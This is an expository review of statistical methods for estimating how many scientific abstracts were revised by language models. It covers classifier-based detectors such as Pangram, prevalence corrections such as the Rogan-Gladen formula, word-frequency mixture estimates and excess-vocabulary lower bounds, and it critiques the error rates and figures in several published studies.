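Askitas (2025), in *The Behavioral Signature of GenAI in Scientific Communication*, used only logistic regression, on abstracts of discussion papers from IZA, a labour economics institute in Bonn. The training data paired abstracts from 2010 to 2020 with versions that GPT-3.5 had "optimised". Besides word weights, the classifier used five general measures, such as length and the share of distinct words. It reached 97% accuracy on held-out text, about the same as Cong and Zhu's neural networks.

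A logistic regression is easy to inspect because each word has one weight. The words that most strongly indicate GPT include "findings", "notably", "reveals", "utilizing", "furthermore" and "leveraging". The words that most strongly indicate a human author are plainer, such as "use", "large", "evidence", "paper" and "people". "Labour" also indicates a human author, presumably because GPT-3.5 tends to change British spelling to American. An abstract that an economist writes unaided using "labor" therefore lacks this small piece of evidence for a human author.

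Askitas applied the classifier to newer abstracts. The average probability was about 13% for 2010 to 2020 and 32% after March 2023, a rise of 19 points. The reported 95% confidence interval for the rise is 7.9 to 12.0 points, which excludes 19, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or refer to something else. Askitas also dates ChatGPT's release to March 2023, but it was released in November 2022. This error matters little for the classifier because the earlier period ends in 2020. The training abstracts also came from this earlier period. If the 13% includes them, it is probably too low, because a classifier does better on texts it has already seen, and the rise is then too large.

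### Pangram and other general-purpose detectors

In recent studies, researchers often pay for a commercial detector, most often Pangram, instead of training their own classifier. Its makers, Emi and Spero (2024), describe it in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* as a neural network trained on many kinds of writing and the output of many language models, whereas the academic classifiers are trained on abstracts and the output of a single model.

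Emi and Spero started with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, including reviews, news and student essays. For a human document, they had an LLM write a "synthetic mirror", a new text of the same kind on the same subject. For an essay, the LLM might write a title and then a new essay to go with it.

Mirroring all 28 million documents would cost too much. It would also be wasteful, because most human and machine texts are so easy to tell apart that the network soon stops learning from them. So Emi and Spero train a first version on a small part of the pool, run it over the rest and collect the human documents it wrongly flags as machine-written. They add these documents and their mirrors to the training data and train again. This procedure, called hard negative mining, is the main reason for Pangram's low false positive rate.

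Training a classifier on the kind of text it will judge can reduce its errors. Emi and Spero left all email out of their network's training data, then tested it on messages from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of them. After they retrained it with most of the Enron messages included, it made no errors on 1,000 held-out messages. Bao and colleagues similarly concluded that a simple classifier trained on the right kind of text can beat a more sophisticated one trained on other text.

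Mirrors pose a problem for counting LLM-revised abstracts because the LLM writes them from scratch. In *How do we know if writing is AI?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) illustrates the technique with economics papers by giving an LLM the title, the section and the first 60 words of a passage and having it continue for about 550 words. A detector trained on such texts learns what an LLM writes when it generates the content itself, but in a revised abstract the author has already chosen what each sentence is about.

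### What the 2025 audit measured

Emi and Spero reported 99% accuracy on their own benchmark, so an outside check was needed. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and RoBERTa, an older open-source detector. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four LLMs then wrote a counterpart to each passage, with instructions to keep the substance and structure but change the wording.

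With the cut-off at one half, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, OriginalityAI flagged 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa 95%. RoBERTa is a neural network much like the successful detectors, but its training examples came from GPT-2, a 2019 model, which illustrates how much more the training data matters than the design.

Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine-written passages, depending on the LLM. GPTZero missed slightly fewer for three of the four models, and OriginalityAI missed up to 37%. Pangram's clear lead in the audit's summary comes partly from another comparison, in which Jabarian and Imas chose the best cut-off for each detector and genre and then scored the detectors on the same passages. Pangram's cut-offs ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. Cut-offs can't be chosen this way for unlabelled abstracts, because the method requires knowing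 which passages were machine-written.

The novels may also have made the task too easy. Some of the old excerpts have no full stops, which raises the average reading level of the human excerpts to grade 45, compared with about 8 to 10 for the machine versions. A detector could recognise some of the novels by punctuation alone, and novels make up half of the collection.

None of the audit's passages is scientific, and none of its machine text is a revision of human writing. The audit is good evidence that Pangram rarely flags human writing as machine-written, at least in these genres, but it is almost no help in estimating how many LLM-revised abstracts Pangram would detect. GPTZero missed at most 3% of the machine text in the audit, but about three quarters of the abstracts from papers that declared AI use. Improvements to GPTZero between the two tests may explain part of that gap, but most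 of it is probably because revised text is harder to detect than text written entirely by a model.

### Tests on scientific text and on edited text

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has since tested newer versions of the detectors on scientific writing. Its human texts included 165 passages of about 500 words from arXiv papers written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged one. The true false-positive rate could still be almost 2% for a detector that flagged none, and only 33 scientists wrote the passages. But the passages are scientific writing, as preprint abstracts are, and the results compare well with the 1.7% to 5.9% of Cong and Zhu's two-way classifiers.

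Pangram detected all 99 scientific passages that three recent LLMs wrote when Epoch AI gave them a short prompt with a topic. When Epoch AI instead gave the LLMs five passages by a scientist and asked for a new piece in the same style, Pangram missed 25 of 99, far more than in fiction or blogging. It missed Gemini 3.1 Pro's passages most often, 16 of 33. An LLM revising an abstract also works from the author's prose, so the 25% miss rate is probably a better guide to Pangram's performance on revised abstracts than the 0% rate.

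Pangram's makers recognise that most people don't have a chatbot write from nothing. Their announcement of an open release cites an OpenAI study in which two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT concerned text that the user supplied. The Decoder reported that, for version 3.0, the company had LLMs edit human texts to varying degrees and trained the detector to recognise how much AI was involved. According to Pangram's model card for version 3.1 (2026), the detector splits a document into windows and labels each one as human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated.

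This suits LLM-revised abstracts much better than a choice between human and machine, but researchers must decide which labels to count. "Light" assistance includes translation as well as spelling and grammar corrections. The detector also needs at least 75 words. If arXiv abstract lengths follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Cong and Zhu report, about 6% of abstracts are too short.

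AI-edited text is still hard to identify with other methods. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) used a logistic regression on 14 measures of style to sort texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. The regression recognised 89% of the generated texts but misclassified 32% of the edited ones as human. Cong and Zhu's seven-way classifiers misclassified at most 2.6% of revisions as human. They used far more detailed information about wording and were trained on text produced with the same prompts as the test text.

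Pangram reports that Pangram 4, released in July 2026, catches 99.66% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.0041% of human text, or one document in 24,000, according to The Decoder. But the second figure comes from a million samples of English web text, according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, so it may not apply to abstracts. Running the detector on papers from before ChatGPT is a more relevant check. Goldsmith-Pinkham, who received $5,000 of free credits from Pangram, ran it on economics papers from arXiv and the National Bureau of Economic Research, and it classified almost none of those from 2022 as AI.

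Pangram updates its classifier often, so shares measured with different versions are not strictly comparable, and part of an apparent rise could come from an upgrade. Version 3.3, for example, came out in May, two months before version 4, and Pangram (2026) lists better recall on the latest LLMs and fewer false positives on non-native English among its changes. The company planned to withdraw version 3 at the end of September 2026, after which nobody outside it could exactly repeat a measurement made with that version. Researchers who need a classifier that does not change can use the models from the open release or train their own.

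## Turning flagged abstracts into an estimated share

The share of abstracts that a classifier flags includes false positives and omits revised abstracts that the classifier missed. A simple formula corrects for both errors if the analyst knows the classifier's recall and false positive rate on the abstracts being studied. However, nobody has measured recall well on abstracts that real authors revised with a language model.

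### The formula

Call the prevalence p, the recall R and the false positive rate F. LLM-revised abstracts make up a share p of the collection and the classifier flags a fraction R of them, so they add pR to the flagged share. The remaining abstracts make up 1 − p, and the classifier flags a fraction F of those. Therefore

flagged share = pR + (1 − p)F

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − F) / (R − F)

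In the earlier example of 1,000 abstracts, the classifier had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and it flagged 13.5% of the abstracts. Subtracting the false positive rate from the flagged share leaves 8.5 points. Dividing that by 0.85, the recall minus the false positive rate, gives the true share of 10%.

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) sets this out for medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. *Unsupervised Recalibration* (2019) credits the idea to Gart and Buck (1966). Epidemiologists call recall "sensitivity" and 1 − F "specificity".

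The formula fails if R equals F, because the classifier then flags both kinds of abstract equally often and the flagged share doesn't depend on p. If R and F are close, a small error in either causes a large error in the estimate of p. For example, the commercial detector ZeroGPT had a recall of 60.5% and a false positive rate of 39.2% on biomedical preprints. If LLMs had revised 10% of a collection, ZeroGPT would flag 41.3% of it, and the formula would return 10% with these rates. But an analyst who put F at 38.2%, one percentage point too low, would get 14%.

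The result can also be negative or above 100%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that this happens when the assumed R and F could not have produced the observed flagged share at any prevalence. This is a useful check on the assumptions. For example, if a classifier that does better than chance flags 65% of a large collection, its recall there must be at least about 65%.

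### Subtracting false positives without dividing

Suppose a classifier flags 20% of a month's abstracts and its false positive rate is 7.75%, as it was for the seven-way classifiers of Cong and Zhu. The estimate then depends on the recall:

| Recall | Estimate from the formula | Flagged share minus F |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13.4% | 12.25% |
| 80% | 17.0% | 12.25% |
| 60% | 23.4% | 12.25% |

The seven-way classifiers caught about 99% of the revisions that GPT-3.5 made for the test. The lower rows apply if real authors make lighter edits, which are harder to detect. A recall of 60% is plausible, because the detector GPTZero caught 93% of synthetic revisions of biomedical preprints but only 24% of the abstracts from papers that declared AI use. If GPTZero flagged 5% of a collection with a false positive rate of 1.7%, a recall of 93% would imply a prevalence of 3.6%, and a recall of 24% would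 imply 14.7%.

Cong and Zhu only do the subtraction shown in the last column, which gives 12.25% whatever the recall is. Subtracting F gives the true share multiplied by R − F, which is 91% of the true share in the top row and 52% in the bottom row.

The estimates by field come from the two-way classifier for comprehensive revisions, which had a recall of 98.9% and a false positive rate of 1.7% on held-out text. They leave out the division by recall minus the false positive rate. If the classifier catches real revisions as reliably as synthetic ones, including that step would raise the computer science estimate only from 22% to 22.6%. If its recall on real revisions were 80%, the same data would give 28%, and with a recall of 60% they would give 38%.

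Comparisons over time or between fields are safer than the estimated shares themselves. If R and F stay the same, subtraction shrinks every estimate by the same factor, so a month with twice the true share still has twice the estimated share.

### Which months belong in the baseline

Cong and Zhu calculate F by averaging the share of abstracts flagged before November 2022. Their data begin in January 2021, so the average appears to include January to September 2021, the months that supplied the training abstracts. A classifier makes fewer mistakes on texts it was trained on, so including these months pulls the average below the false positive rate on new text.

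If half of the texts were human, the reported precision and recall imply that F for the clarity classifier is about 1.9% on the training abstracts and 4.1% on the held-out ones. Nine of the 22 baseline months are training months, so the average would be about 3.2%. If the true rate in 2023 was still 4.1%, subtracting 3.2% leaves just under one percentage point of false alarms in the estimate. Weighting the months by their number of papers hardly changes this, because the training months contain about 40% of the baseline papers.

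For the comprehensive classifier, which produced the field estimates, the two rates are about 0.8% and 1.7%, and the overcount is about 0.4 points. In computer science, the overcount and the missing division nearly cancel, since subtracting 0.4 points from 22% and dividing by 0.972 gives 22.2%. In mathematics, the overcount is more than a tenth of the 3.5% estimate. These calculations use rates pooled over all fields, although each field had its own classifier. Cong and Zhu note that errors are more frequent in fields with little training data, such as economics and finance, so the overcount may well be larger there.

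The overcount matters most for the first months after ChatGPT's release. Cong and Zhu estimate that LLMs revised 0.47% of abstracts in January 2023, which is about the size of the leftover false alarms. They describe the rise to 13.8% in December as a "740-fold increase", but 13.8% is about 29 times 0.47%. Even that ratio is unreliable, because the January figure could be mostly error.

An easy remedy is to average only the months from October 2021 to October 2022. None of those abstracts were in the training data, and they are closer in time to the 2023 abstracts.

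### Testing the estimated share with simulated mixtures

Accuracy on single abstracts does not directly measure the error in an estimated share, because missed revisions and false alarms partly cancel out. Bao and colleagues therefore tested the estimated share itself on 10,000 random mixtures of held-out abstracts from each collection.

For each test, they picked a random target share of LLM-revised abstracts between 0% and 100%, say 30%. They then drew some revised abstracts at random and added enough human ones to reach that share. If the human abstracts ran out, they used all of them and recalculated the true share. They ran all the tests separately for countries with and without legal access to ChatGPT.

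The average errors they report cover all mixtures, but the error depends heavily on the true share. For arXiv, with a recall of 92.8% and a false positive rate of 3.9%, the flagged share should on average be:

| True share | Flagged share | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9% | +3.9 |
| 10% | 12.8% | +2.8 |
| 35% | 35.0% | 0 |
| 70% | 66.1% | −3.9 |
| 100% | 92.8% | −7.2 |

Averaging the size of these errors over all possible shares gives 3.0 points, very close to the 3.1 that Bao and colleagues measured. The same calculation gives 1.6 points for the biomedical archives, which also matches the measured error. For the journal articles it gives 0.7 points, compared with a measured 1.1, presumably because chance has a larger effect with only 70 abstracts of each kind. The simulations therefore add little to what the recall and false positive rate already imply, and the formula would have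 removed most of the error.

Bao and colleagues do not describe such a correction, although their classifier flagged between 2.0% and 4.5% of preprints from before ChatGPT. Their main estimate, that authors had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints by August 2023, thus appears to be the raw flagged share. Correcting it with the recall and false positive rate from their own tests would lower it to about 10% if all the preprints came from arXiv and to 11% if they all came from the biomedical archives.

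Simulated mixtures are the standard test in quantification, the branch of machine learning that estimates what share of a collection belongs to each class. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out that this test changes the proportions of the classes but not the classes themselves, because the researcher draws at random from each class. The revised abstracts in a mixture come from the same six prompts as the training data, so the simulations cannot show what happens when authors use other prompts. Only the revisions in the articles with declared AI use were produced by real authors.

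### Setting the threshold on old papers

Bao and colleagues flag an abstract when the classifier gives a probability above one half that a language model revised it. An analyst can instead choose a threshold that gives a known false positive rate. To find it, the analyst runs the classifier on abstracts from before ChatGPT and sets the threshold just below the few highest scores.

Unslop (2026) set its detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.4% of 2,000 arXiv papers from 2021 and 2022, or eight papers, and then applied the detector to papers from 2023 to 2026. It scored the main text of each paper because an abstract can score much lower than the rest of the paper. One paper's abstract scored below 20% while its main text scored above 70%. The procedure would be the same for abstracts.

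With F at 0.4%, subtracting a baseline hardly changes the estimate. F comes from a count of only eight papers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2% and 0.8%, but that uncertainty is still small compared with a flagged share of 20% or 30%.

The disadvantage of a strict threshold is that it misses revised papers with middling scores, which light revision is likely to produce. The detector's makers say it catches 85% of AI-written academic text at this setting. The reported shares are not corrected for the text it misses and are described as lower bounds.

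The flagged share understates the true share only when missed papers outnumber false alarms. With a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 0.4%, this requires a true share above about 2.6%. The detector flagged 65% of recent computer science papers, so the true share there is very probably higher, as long as the false positive rate has not risen since 2022. In mathematics it flagged 0.7%, and at a false positive rate of 0.4% more than half of those flags would be false alarms. It flagged none of the 200 older mathematics papers, but with so few papers, the false positive rate in that field could still be as high as 1.5%.

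### Using probabilities instead of labels

A yes-or-no label treats a probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. The simplest way to keep that difference is to average the probabilities over the collection, as Askitas did for economics abstracts.

However, a classifier's probabilities depend on the mix of classes in its training data. A classifier trained on pairs gets equal numbers of human and revised abstracts, so it should output about 0.5 when an abstract gives no evidence either way. But if LLMs revised only 10% of the collection, the right probability for such an abstract is 0.1. Averaging the probabilities therefore overestimates the share when revision is rare and underestimates it when revision is very common. This is probably one reason why Askitas found an average of 13% for 2010 to 2020, when the true share was practically zero.

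Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, solve this by estimating the share and the probabilities in turn:

1. Start with the share of revised abstracts in the training data, here 50%.
2. Adjust every abstract's probability to fit the current estimate of the share. If the estimate is 10%, for example, a score of 0.9 falls to 0.5.
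3. Average the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate of the share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a classifier scores 200 of 1,000 abstracts at 0.9 and the other 800 at 0.1. The iterative method starts with the average score, 26%, then gives 18%, 15% and 14% in the next rounds and settles at 12.5%. The correction formula gives the same answer. If the scores are accurate for the training mix, the classifier gives 0.9 to 90% of revised abstracts and 10% of human ones, and (20 − 10) / (90 − 10) is 12.5%. The two methods can differ only when scores take more than two values, because the iterative method then also uses the classifier's confidence.

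Saerens and colleagues compared their method with the correction formula on artificial data. When the true share was 10%, their method estimated 14.7% and the formula 18.1%. When it was 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. On three medical data sets with a true share of 20%, their method was closer for diabetes and breast cancer, but the formula was closer for liver disorders.

The comparison was probably unfair to the formula, because they measured its recall and false positive rate on the training data. This mistake, like including training months in a baseline, leaves too many false alarms in the estimate when the true share is low. *Unsupervised Recalibration* reports an experiment in which the two methods did not differ significantly when the classes were equal in training and the true share was 5%. When the training share was 5% and the true share was 50%, the iterative method came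 close to the true share, but the formula did not do so reliably.

Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, sort labelled examples by score into perhaps eight bins and record what fraction of each class falls into each bin. They then find the mix of the two classes' patterns that best matches the scores in the unlabelled collection. Their method estimates the patterns and the share together, so its interval for the share reflects the limited size of both the labelled and the unlabelled data.

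For abstracts, these methods may gain little over the formula. Cong and Zhu report that nearly all of their classifiers' scores are far from one half, so the scores add little information to the labels. But the bins can reveal a mismatch between real and synthetic revisions, which a single flagged share cannot. If many real revisions are lighter than the synthetic ones, their scores should collect in the middle bins, and no mix of the two known patterns will then fit the whole collection.

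### The assumption behind every correction

All of these corrections assume that human abstracts in the collection look like the human abstracts used to test the classifier, that revised ones look like the revised test abstracts, and that only the proportions differ. González and colleagues call this "prior probability shift". They cite a proof that, under this assumption, the error of the correction formula tends to zero as the collection grows. If the assumption fails, R and F from the test do not apply to the collection, and adding more abstracts reduces the random error in the estimate but not the bias.

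They also say that the assumption is "difficult to fulfil or verify" in practice. They tested six methods, including the correction formula, averaged probabilities and the method of Saerens and colleagues, on data in which the classes changed in various ways, and none was reliable under every kind of change. A more elaborate estimation method therefore does not remove the need for good test data.

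Igiraneza and colleagues need a weaker version of the assumption, in which the texts may change as long as the classifier's scores keep the same distribution within each class. This helps with preprints, because research topics change every year and a classifier trained on pairs should pay little attention to topic. The correction formula requires even less, only that R and F are the same in the test and in the collection.

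But even this can fail for abstracts, because lighter edits and newer models may lower R, and changes in people's own vocabulary may raise F. F is easy to measure for abstracts up to October 2022, but nobody has a large set of later abstracts known to be free of LLM revision. There has never been a large set of real LLM revisions for measuring R, and the best evidence is still the 70 articles with declared AI use.

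### Sampling error and the larger errors

Most of the uncertainty in a corrected share can come from the estimate of the false positive rate. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women surveyed in East Africa, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. After correction the estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data were compatible with no infections. About four fifths of the variance came from the false positive rate, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 women without HIV.

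Studies of preprints have far more data. Take again the classifier that flags 20%, with a false positive rate of 7.75% and a recall of 99%, and suppose that it scores 20,000 abstracts, about a month of arXiv papers in 2023. Suppose also that researchers measured F on 32,000 human abstracts, roughly as many as Cong and Zhu held out. The estimate of 13.4% then has these ranges, with 95% intervals in the first two rows:

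| Source of error | Range considered | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in which abstracts appear that month | 19.4% to 20.6% flagged | 12.8% to 14.0% |
| Chance in the test of F | 7.5% to 8.0% | 13.1% to 13.7% |
| F one point higher or lower on new text | 6.75% to 8.75% | 12.5% to 14.4% |
| Lower recall on real revisions | 60% to 99% | 13.4% to 23.4% |

The first row shows the usual sampling error, which is small and shrinks further when a study pools several months. The range in the last row is more than eight times as wide, and a larger collection does not narrow it.

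Sampling error is larger for small fields. Cong and Zhu's data contain 1,158 finance papers from 2023, or about 97 a month. If their year-end estimate of 18% covers only December, its margin of sampling error is roughly eight points either way, and uncertainty about the classifier would widen it.

Whether the false positive rate F or the recall R matters more depends on the true share. With the comprehensive classifier and a true share of 3.5%, misjudging F by one point changes the estimate by about one point, while overstating R by ten points lowers it by about 0.4 points. At a true share of 50%, the same errors change the estimate by about half a point and five points, respectively. Errors in F therefore matter more in estimates for early 2023 or for mathematics, and errors in R matter more in estimates for recent computer science papers.

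A published interval may cover only sampling error. For computer science, unslop reports 59% to 70%, based on about 300 papers. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which means drawing papers at random from the sample, with repeats, many times and measuring how much the flagged share varies. If the detector's recall on these papers is 85%, as reported, the formula gives a true share of 76%, which is outside the interval.

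When nobody has good test data, Edwards and colleagues recommend calculating the estimate for a range of plausible values of recall and false positive rate, leaving out combinations inconsistent with the observed share. If 60% is the lowest plausible recall, the estimate for the classifier that flags 20% would range from about 13% to 23%.

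## Estimates from word frequencies, without labelling single abstracts

Suppose people use "crucial" in 1% of their sentences and a language model uses it in 5%. A collection in which 1.8% of sentences contain the word then looks like a blend of 80% human and 20% machine sentences, and the analyst doesn't have to classify any single sentence. A mixture estimate does this with the whole vocabulary at once. A related method, excess vocabulary, needs no machine-written text because it measures how far the frequency of marker words has risen above its earlier trend.

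### The likelihood, with two words

Liang and colleagues count how often each word occurs in human sentences from 2020 and in sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote from outlines of human text. Call the share of human sentences containing a given word h, and the share of machine sentences containing it m. The probability of a particular sentence, if a person wrote it, is then

P = the product of h for every listed word it contains and 1 − h for every listed word it lacks

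and Q is the same product with m in place of h. If a share α of the collection's sentences came from a model, the probability of the sentence is

(1 − α)P + αQ

Multiplying this over all sentences gives the likelihood of the collection, and the estimate is the α that makes it largest.

Take a list of only two words, "crucial" and "is". Suppose people use them in 1% and 30% of sentences, and the model in 5% and 20%. Among 10,000 sentences one would expect these counts:

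| Words in the sentence | All human | 10% machine | 20% machine | 30% machine | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | 37 | 44 | 51 | 44 |
| Only "crucial" | 70 | 103 | 136 | 169 | 136 |
| Only "is" | 2,970 | 2,863 | 2,756 | 2,649 | 2,756 |
| Neither | 6,930 | 6,997 | 7,064 | 7,131 | 7,064 |

The observed counts match a share of 20%. They would be over 2,000 times less likely at 10%, and about 600 times less likely at 30%. Real counts never match one share so neatly, so the share with the highest likelihood is a compromise between the shares that best fit individual words.

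The formula treats words as independent, which they aren't ("crucial" is often followed by "role"), so the method needs testing on known mixtures. Liang and colleagues mixed sentences from human papers dated January to November 2022 with machine-written ones, which made up between 0% and 25% of each 30,000-sentence mixture. The estimate was within 3.5 percentage points of the truth in every field. The human test papers were at least a year newer than the training papers, so this error includes some effect of ordinary change in vocabulary.

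An error of 3.5 percentage points is small if the true share is 25%, but large if it is 5%. Liang and colleagues also report that the method overestimates low shares and underestimates high ones. For computer science abstracts, it estimated 2.4% in November 2022, when the true share was practically zero, and 22.5% in September 2024. The second figure is near the top of the tested range, so the validation provides little evidence that the method is accurate for higher shares.

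The estimate also depends on which model wrote the training text. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, tested this on peer reviews for machine learning conferences, the kind of text for which the method was first developed. When GPT-3.5 wrote the machine reviews for both training and testing, the method estimated a true share of 15% at one conference as 15.4%. When GPT-4 wrote the machine reviews in the test instead, the estimate rose to 20.3%, evidently because GPT-4 used the words typical of GPT-3.5 even more often than GPT-3.5 did.

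### Sentences that read like a model's

α is the share of sentences that an LLM substantially modified, so it can be far below the share of abstracts that an LLM touched. If every abstract in a collection has ten sentences and a model rewrote one in each, α is 10% although the prevalence is 100%.

The estimate also depends on how heavily the model revised the text. Liang had a model process abstracts from five arXiv subject areas in three ways and then estimated α for the results. Proofreading raised the estimate by only about one percentage point. The estimate was around 50% for restructured abstracts, whose paragraphs were rewritten with the ideas preserved, and up to 97% for fully generated ones.

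An estimate of 20% could therefore mean that LLMs generated 20% of the abstracts or restructured 40% of them. If researchers had an LLM proofread every abstract on arXiv, the estimate would hardly change. Liang and colleagues present this as robustness to minor edits, but it makes the figure too low for anyone who wants to count lightly revised abstracts too, unless the true share is so small that false positives dominate.

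### Why one estimate is 35% and another 18%

Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, compare real abstracts with human abstracts that GPT-3.5 only revised. They gave the model the prompt "Revise the following sentences:" and measured how each word's frequency changed. In computer science, "significant" rose from 0.09 to 0.18 occurrences per abstract and "is" fell from 2.01 to 1.73.

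Changes in real papers can be compared with these changes. Suppose that "is" has fallen by 0.10 per abstract in real papers. That is 36% of the 0.28 it would fall if ChatGPT had revised every abstract. If "significant" has risen by 0.03, that is 33% of the 0.09 it would rise. Geng and Trotta combine the words by least squares, which gives more weight to words with large changes. For these two words, the combined estimate would be just over 35%.

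They estimate how often words would appear without ChatGPT by averaging word frequencies in abstracts from May 2018 to June 2021, assuming that these frequencies would not have changed since. They take the older abstracts from a snapshot of arXiv's records made before ChatGPT's release, so the text can't include later revisions.

Some words recover a known share of revised abstracts better than others, so Geng and Trotta made mixtures with 0% to 50% revised abstracts and chose the best set of words for each. The choice of words probably matters a good deal. Both "is" and "are" fell by more than 10% across arXiv in 2023. Revising abstracts with Geng and Trotta's prompt cut "is" by 9% to 16%, depending on the field, so the fall in "is" alone would mean that ChatGPT had revised most arXiv abstracts, far more than they estimate for any field. Either real authors' revisions removed more of these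 words than the prompt did, or something else was also reducing them.

Their estimate for the latest computer science abstracts is about 35%. Holzwarth and colleagues contrast this with the 18% that Liang's group had estimated for the same kind of abstract in February 2024, and take the gap as a sign of how strongly such results depend on prompts and models. They date the 35% to January 2024, but it covers mid-October 2023 to the first days of January. This makes the gap harder to explain, because LLM use was growing and the earlier period should have the lower estimate.

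Most of the gap between 18% and 35% probably comes from the kind of LLM text each estimate uses as its reference. If writing from an outline changes word frequencies twice as much as revising does, using it as the reference halves the share estimated from the same change in real abstracts. In Liang's tests, restructured abstracts score around 50%, which suggests that a factor of two is about right. An estimate of 18% would then fit a set in which LLMs had restructured about 36% of the abstracts and left the rest alone. The close match with 35% is partly luck, since nobody has shown that the "revise" prompt amounts to restructuring, but both figures could describe the same set of papers.

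Geng and Trotta call their result "LLM impact" instead of a proportion, and point out that a more specific prompt could push it above 100%. When they made test abstracts with a different prompt, which asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite a paragraph from an academic paper, most estimates were too high, though the errors were small when few abstracts were revised.

### Counting the surplus

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) uses no machine-generated text, and so requires no choice of prompt. The idea comes from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during the Covid pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. The data are 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers.

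For each word, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues calculate the share of abstracts that contain it and project the trend from 2021 and 2022 forward to 2024. An earlier version of their paper, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), gives the exact rule. The expected 2024 share is the 2022 share plus twice the growth from 2021 to 2022, or just the 2022 share if the word was declining. For example, a word in 4.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 4.2% in 2022 would be expected in 4.6% in 2024, and anything above that counts as surplus.

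"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, but it is rare. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. Each abstract counts only once per word, so LLMs must have processed at least 5.2% of abstracts to produce this surplus.

The surplus could come from a new research topic or an ordinary change in fashion, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same analysis for earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a surplus of more than one point. The pandemic produced 190 excess words in 2021, nearly all of them content words such as "respiratory". Of the 454 excess words in 2024, 379 were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives. It is hard to think of anything except LLMs that would make authors in every branch of biomedicine start writing "notably" and "crucial" at the same time.

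Counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a set raises the lower bound above what any single word gives. Kobak and colleagues used two sets with no words in common. One contained 291 rare words, chosen automatically, and gave 13.6%. The other contained ten common words, including "across", "additionally" and "insights", chosen by hand to maximize the surplus, and gave 13.4%. The average, 13.5%, is their lower bound for 2024. The agreement shows that the result does not depend on a few words, but an error in the projection used for both sets could affect both estimates.

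The estimate still depends on the choice of words and projection. Gray projects each group of words at its fastest yearly growth between 2017 and 2022, which is stricter. In 2024, the number of papers across all fields containing "additionally", "crucial" or "valuable" exceeded this projection by 11.2% of all papers in a search of full texts, but by only 6.3% in a search of titles and abstracts. Gray used the colours "red", "blue" and "yellow" as a control, since LLMs would not be expected to overuse them. Their surplus was 0.6% in full texts and almost zero in abstracts.

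All these estimates are lower bounds only if the projection is right. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) calls its figure a "conditional lower bound", which holds if the old trend would have continued and nobody's unaided writing contributed to the surplus. If researchers have picked up "crucial" from reading LLM prose, some of the surplus comes from abstracts that no LLM revised. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (Thelwall and Kousha, 2026) also found that some marker words became less frequent between 2024 and 2025 while others kept rising.

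### A tighter bound

The surplus leaves out revised abstracts that would have contained the marker word anyway. Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 13.5% figure, correct for this with one division.

Let q be the observed share of abstracts with the word, h the share expected without LLMs, m the share among LLM-revised abstracts, and p the prevalence. The presence of the word then works like a classifier's flag, with h as the false positive rate and m as the recall, so the correction formula gives

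p = (q − h) / (m − h)

As with classifiers, nobody knows m for real revisions. But m can't be more than 1, and putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as possible, so

p ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h)

In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts in Holzwarth and colleagues' biomedical collection contained "these", compared with 33% projected from the 2018 to 2022 trend. The 17-point surplus can only have come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word. If the projection is right, LLMs must therefore have revised at least 25% of the abstracts (0.17 / 0.67). If 80% of revised abstracts contain "these", the prevalence is 36%.

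The bound gets closer to the truth as m approaches 1, which is why sets of words help. Hardly any single word appears in every abstract an LLM has revised. In the Korean study, even the most frequent marker appeared in at most 88% of the abstracts that models had written. With a large enough set, nearly every revised abstract contains at least one of the words. But enlarging the set also raises h, the share of human abstracts that contain at least one of them, and when h is almost 1, LLM revision can barely raise that share any further.

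Holzwarth and colleagues take all of the 379 style words that fall below a frequency cut-off. They try 19 cut-offs, discard any that give a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, and keep the one with the highest bound. For abstracts from December 2025, the 200 rarest words gave a bound of only 11%, less than the word "these" gave on its own, while the best set gave 68%. With that set, the bound is 9% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 53% for all of 2025.

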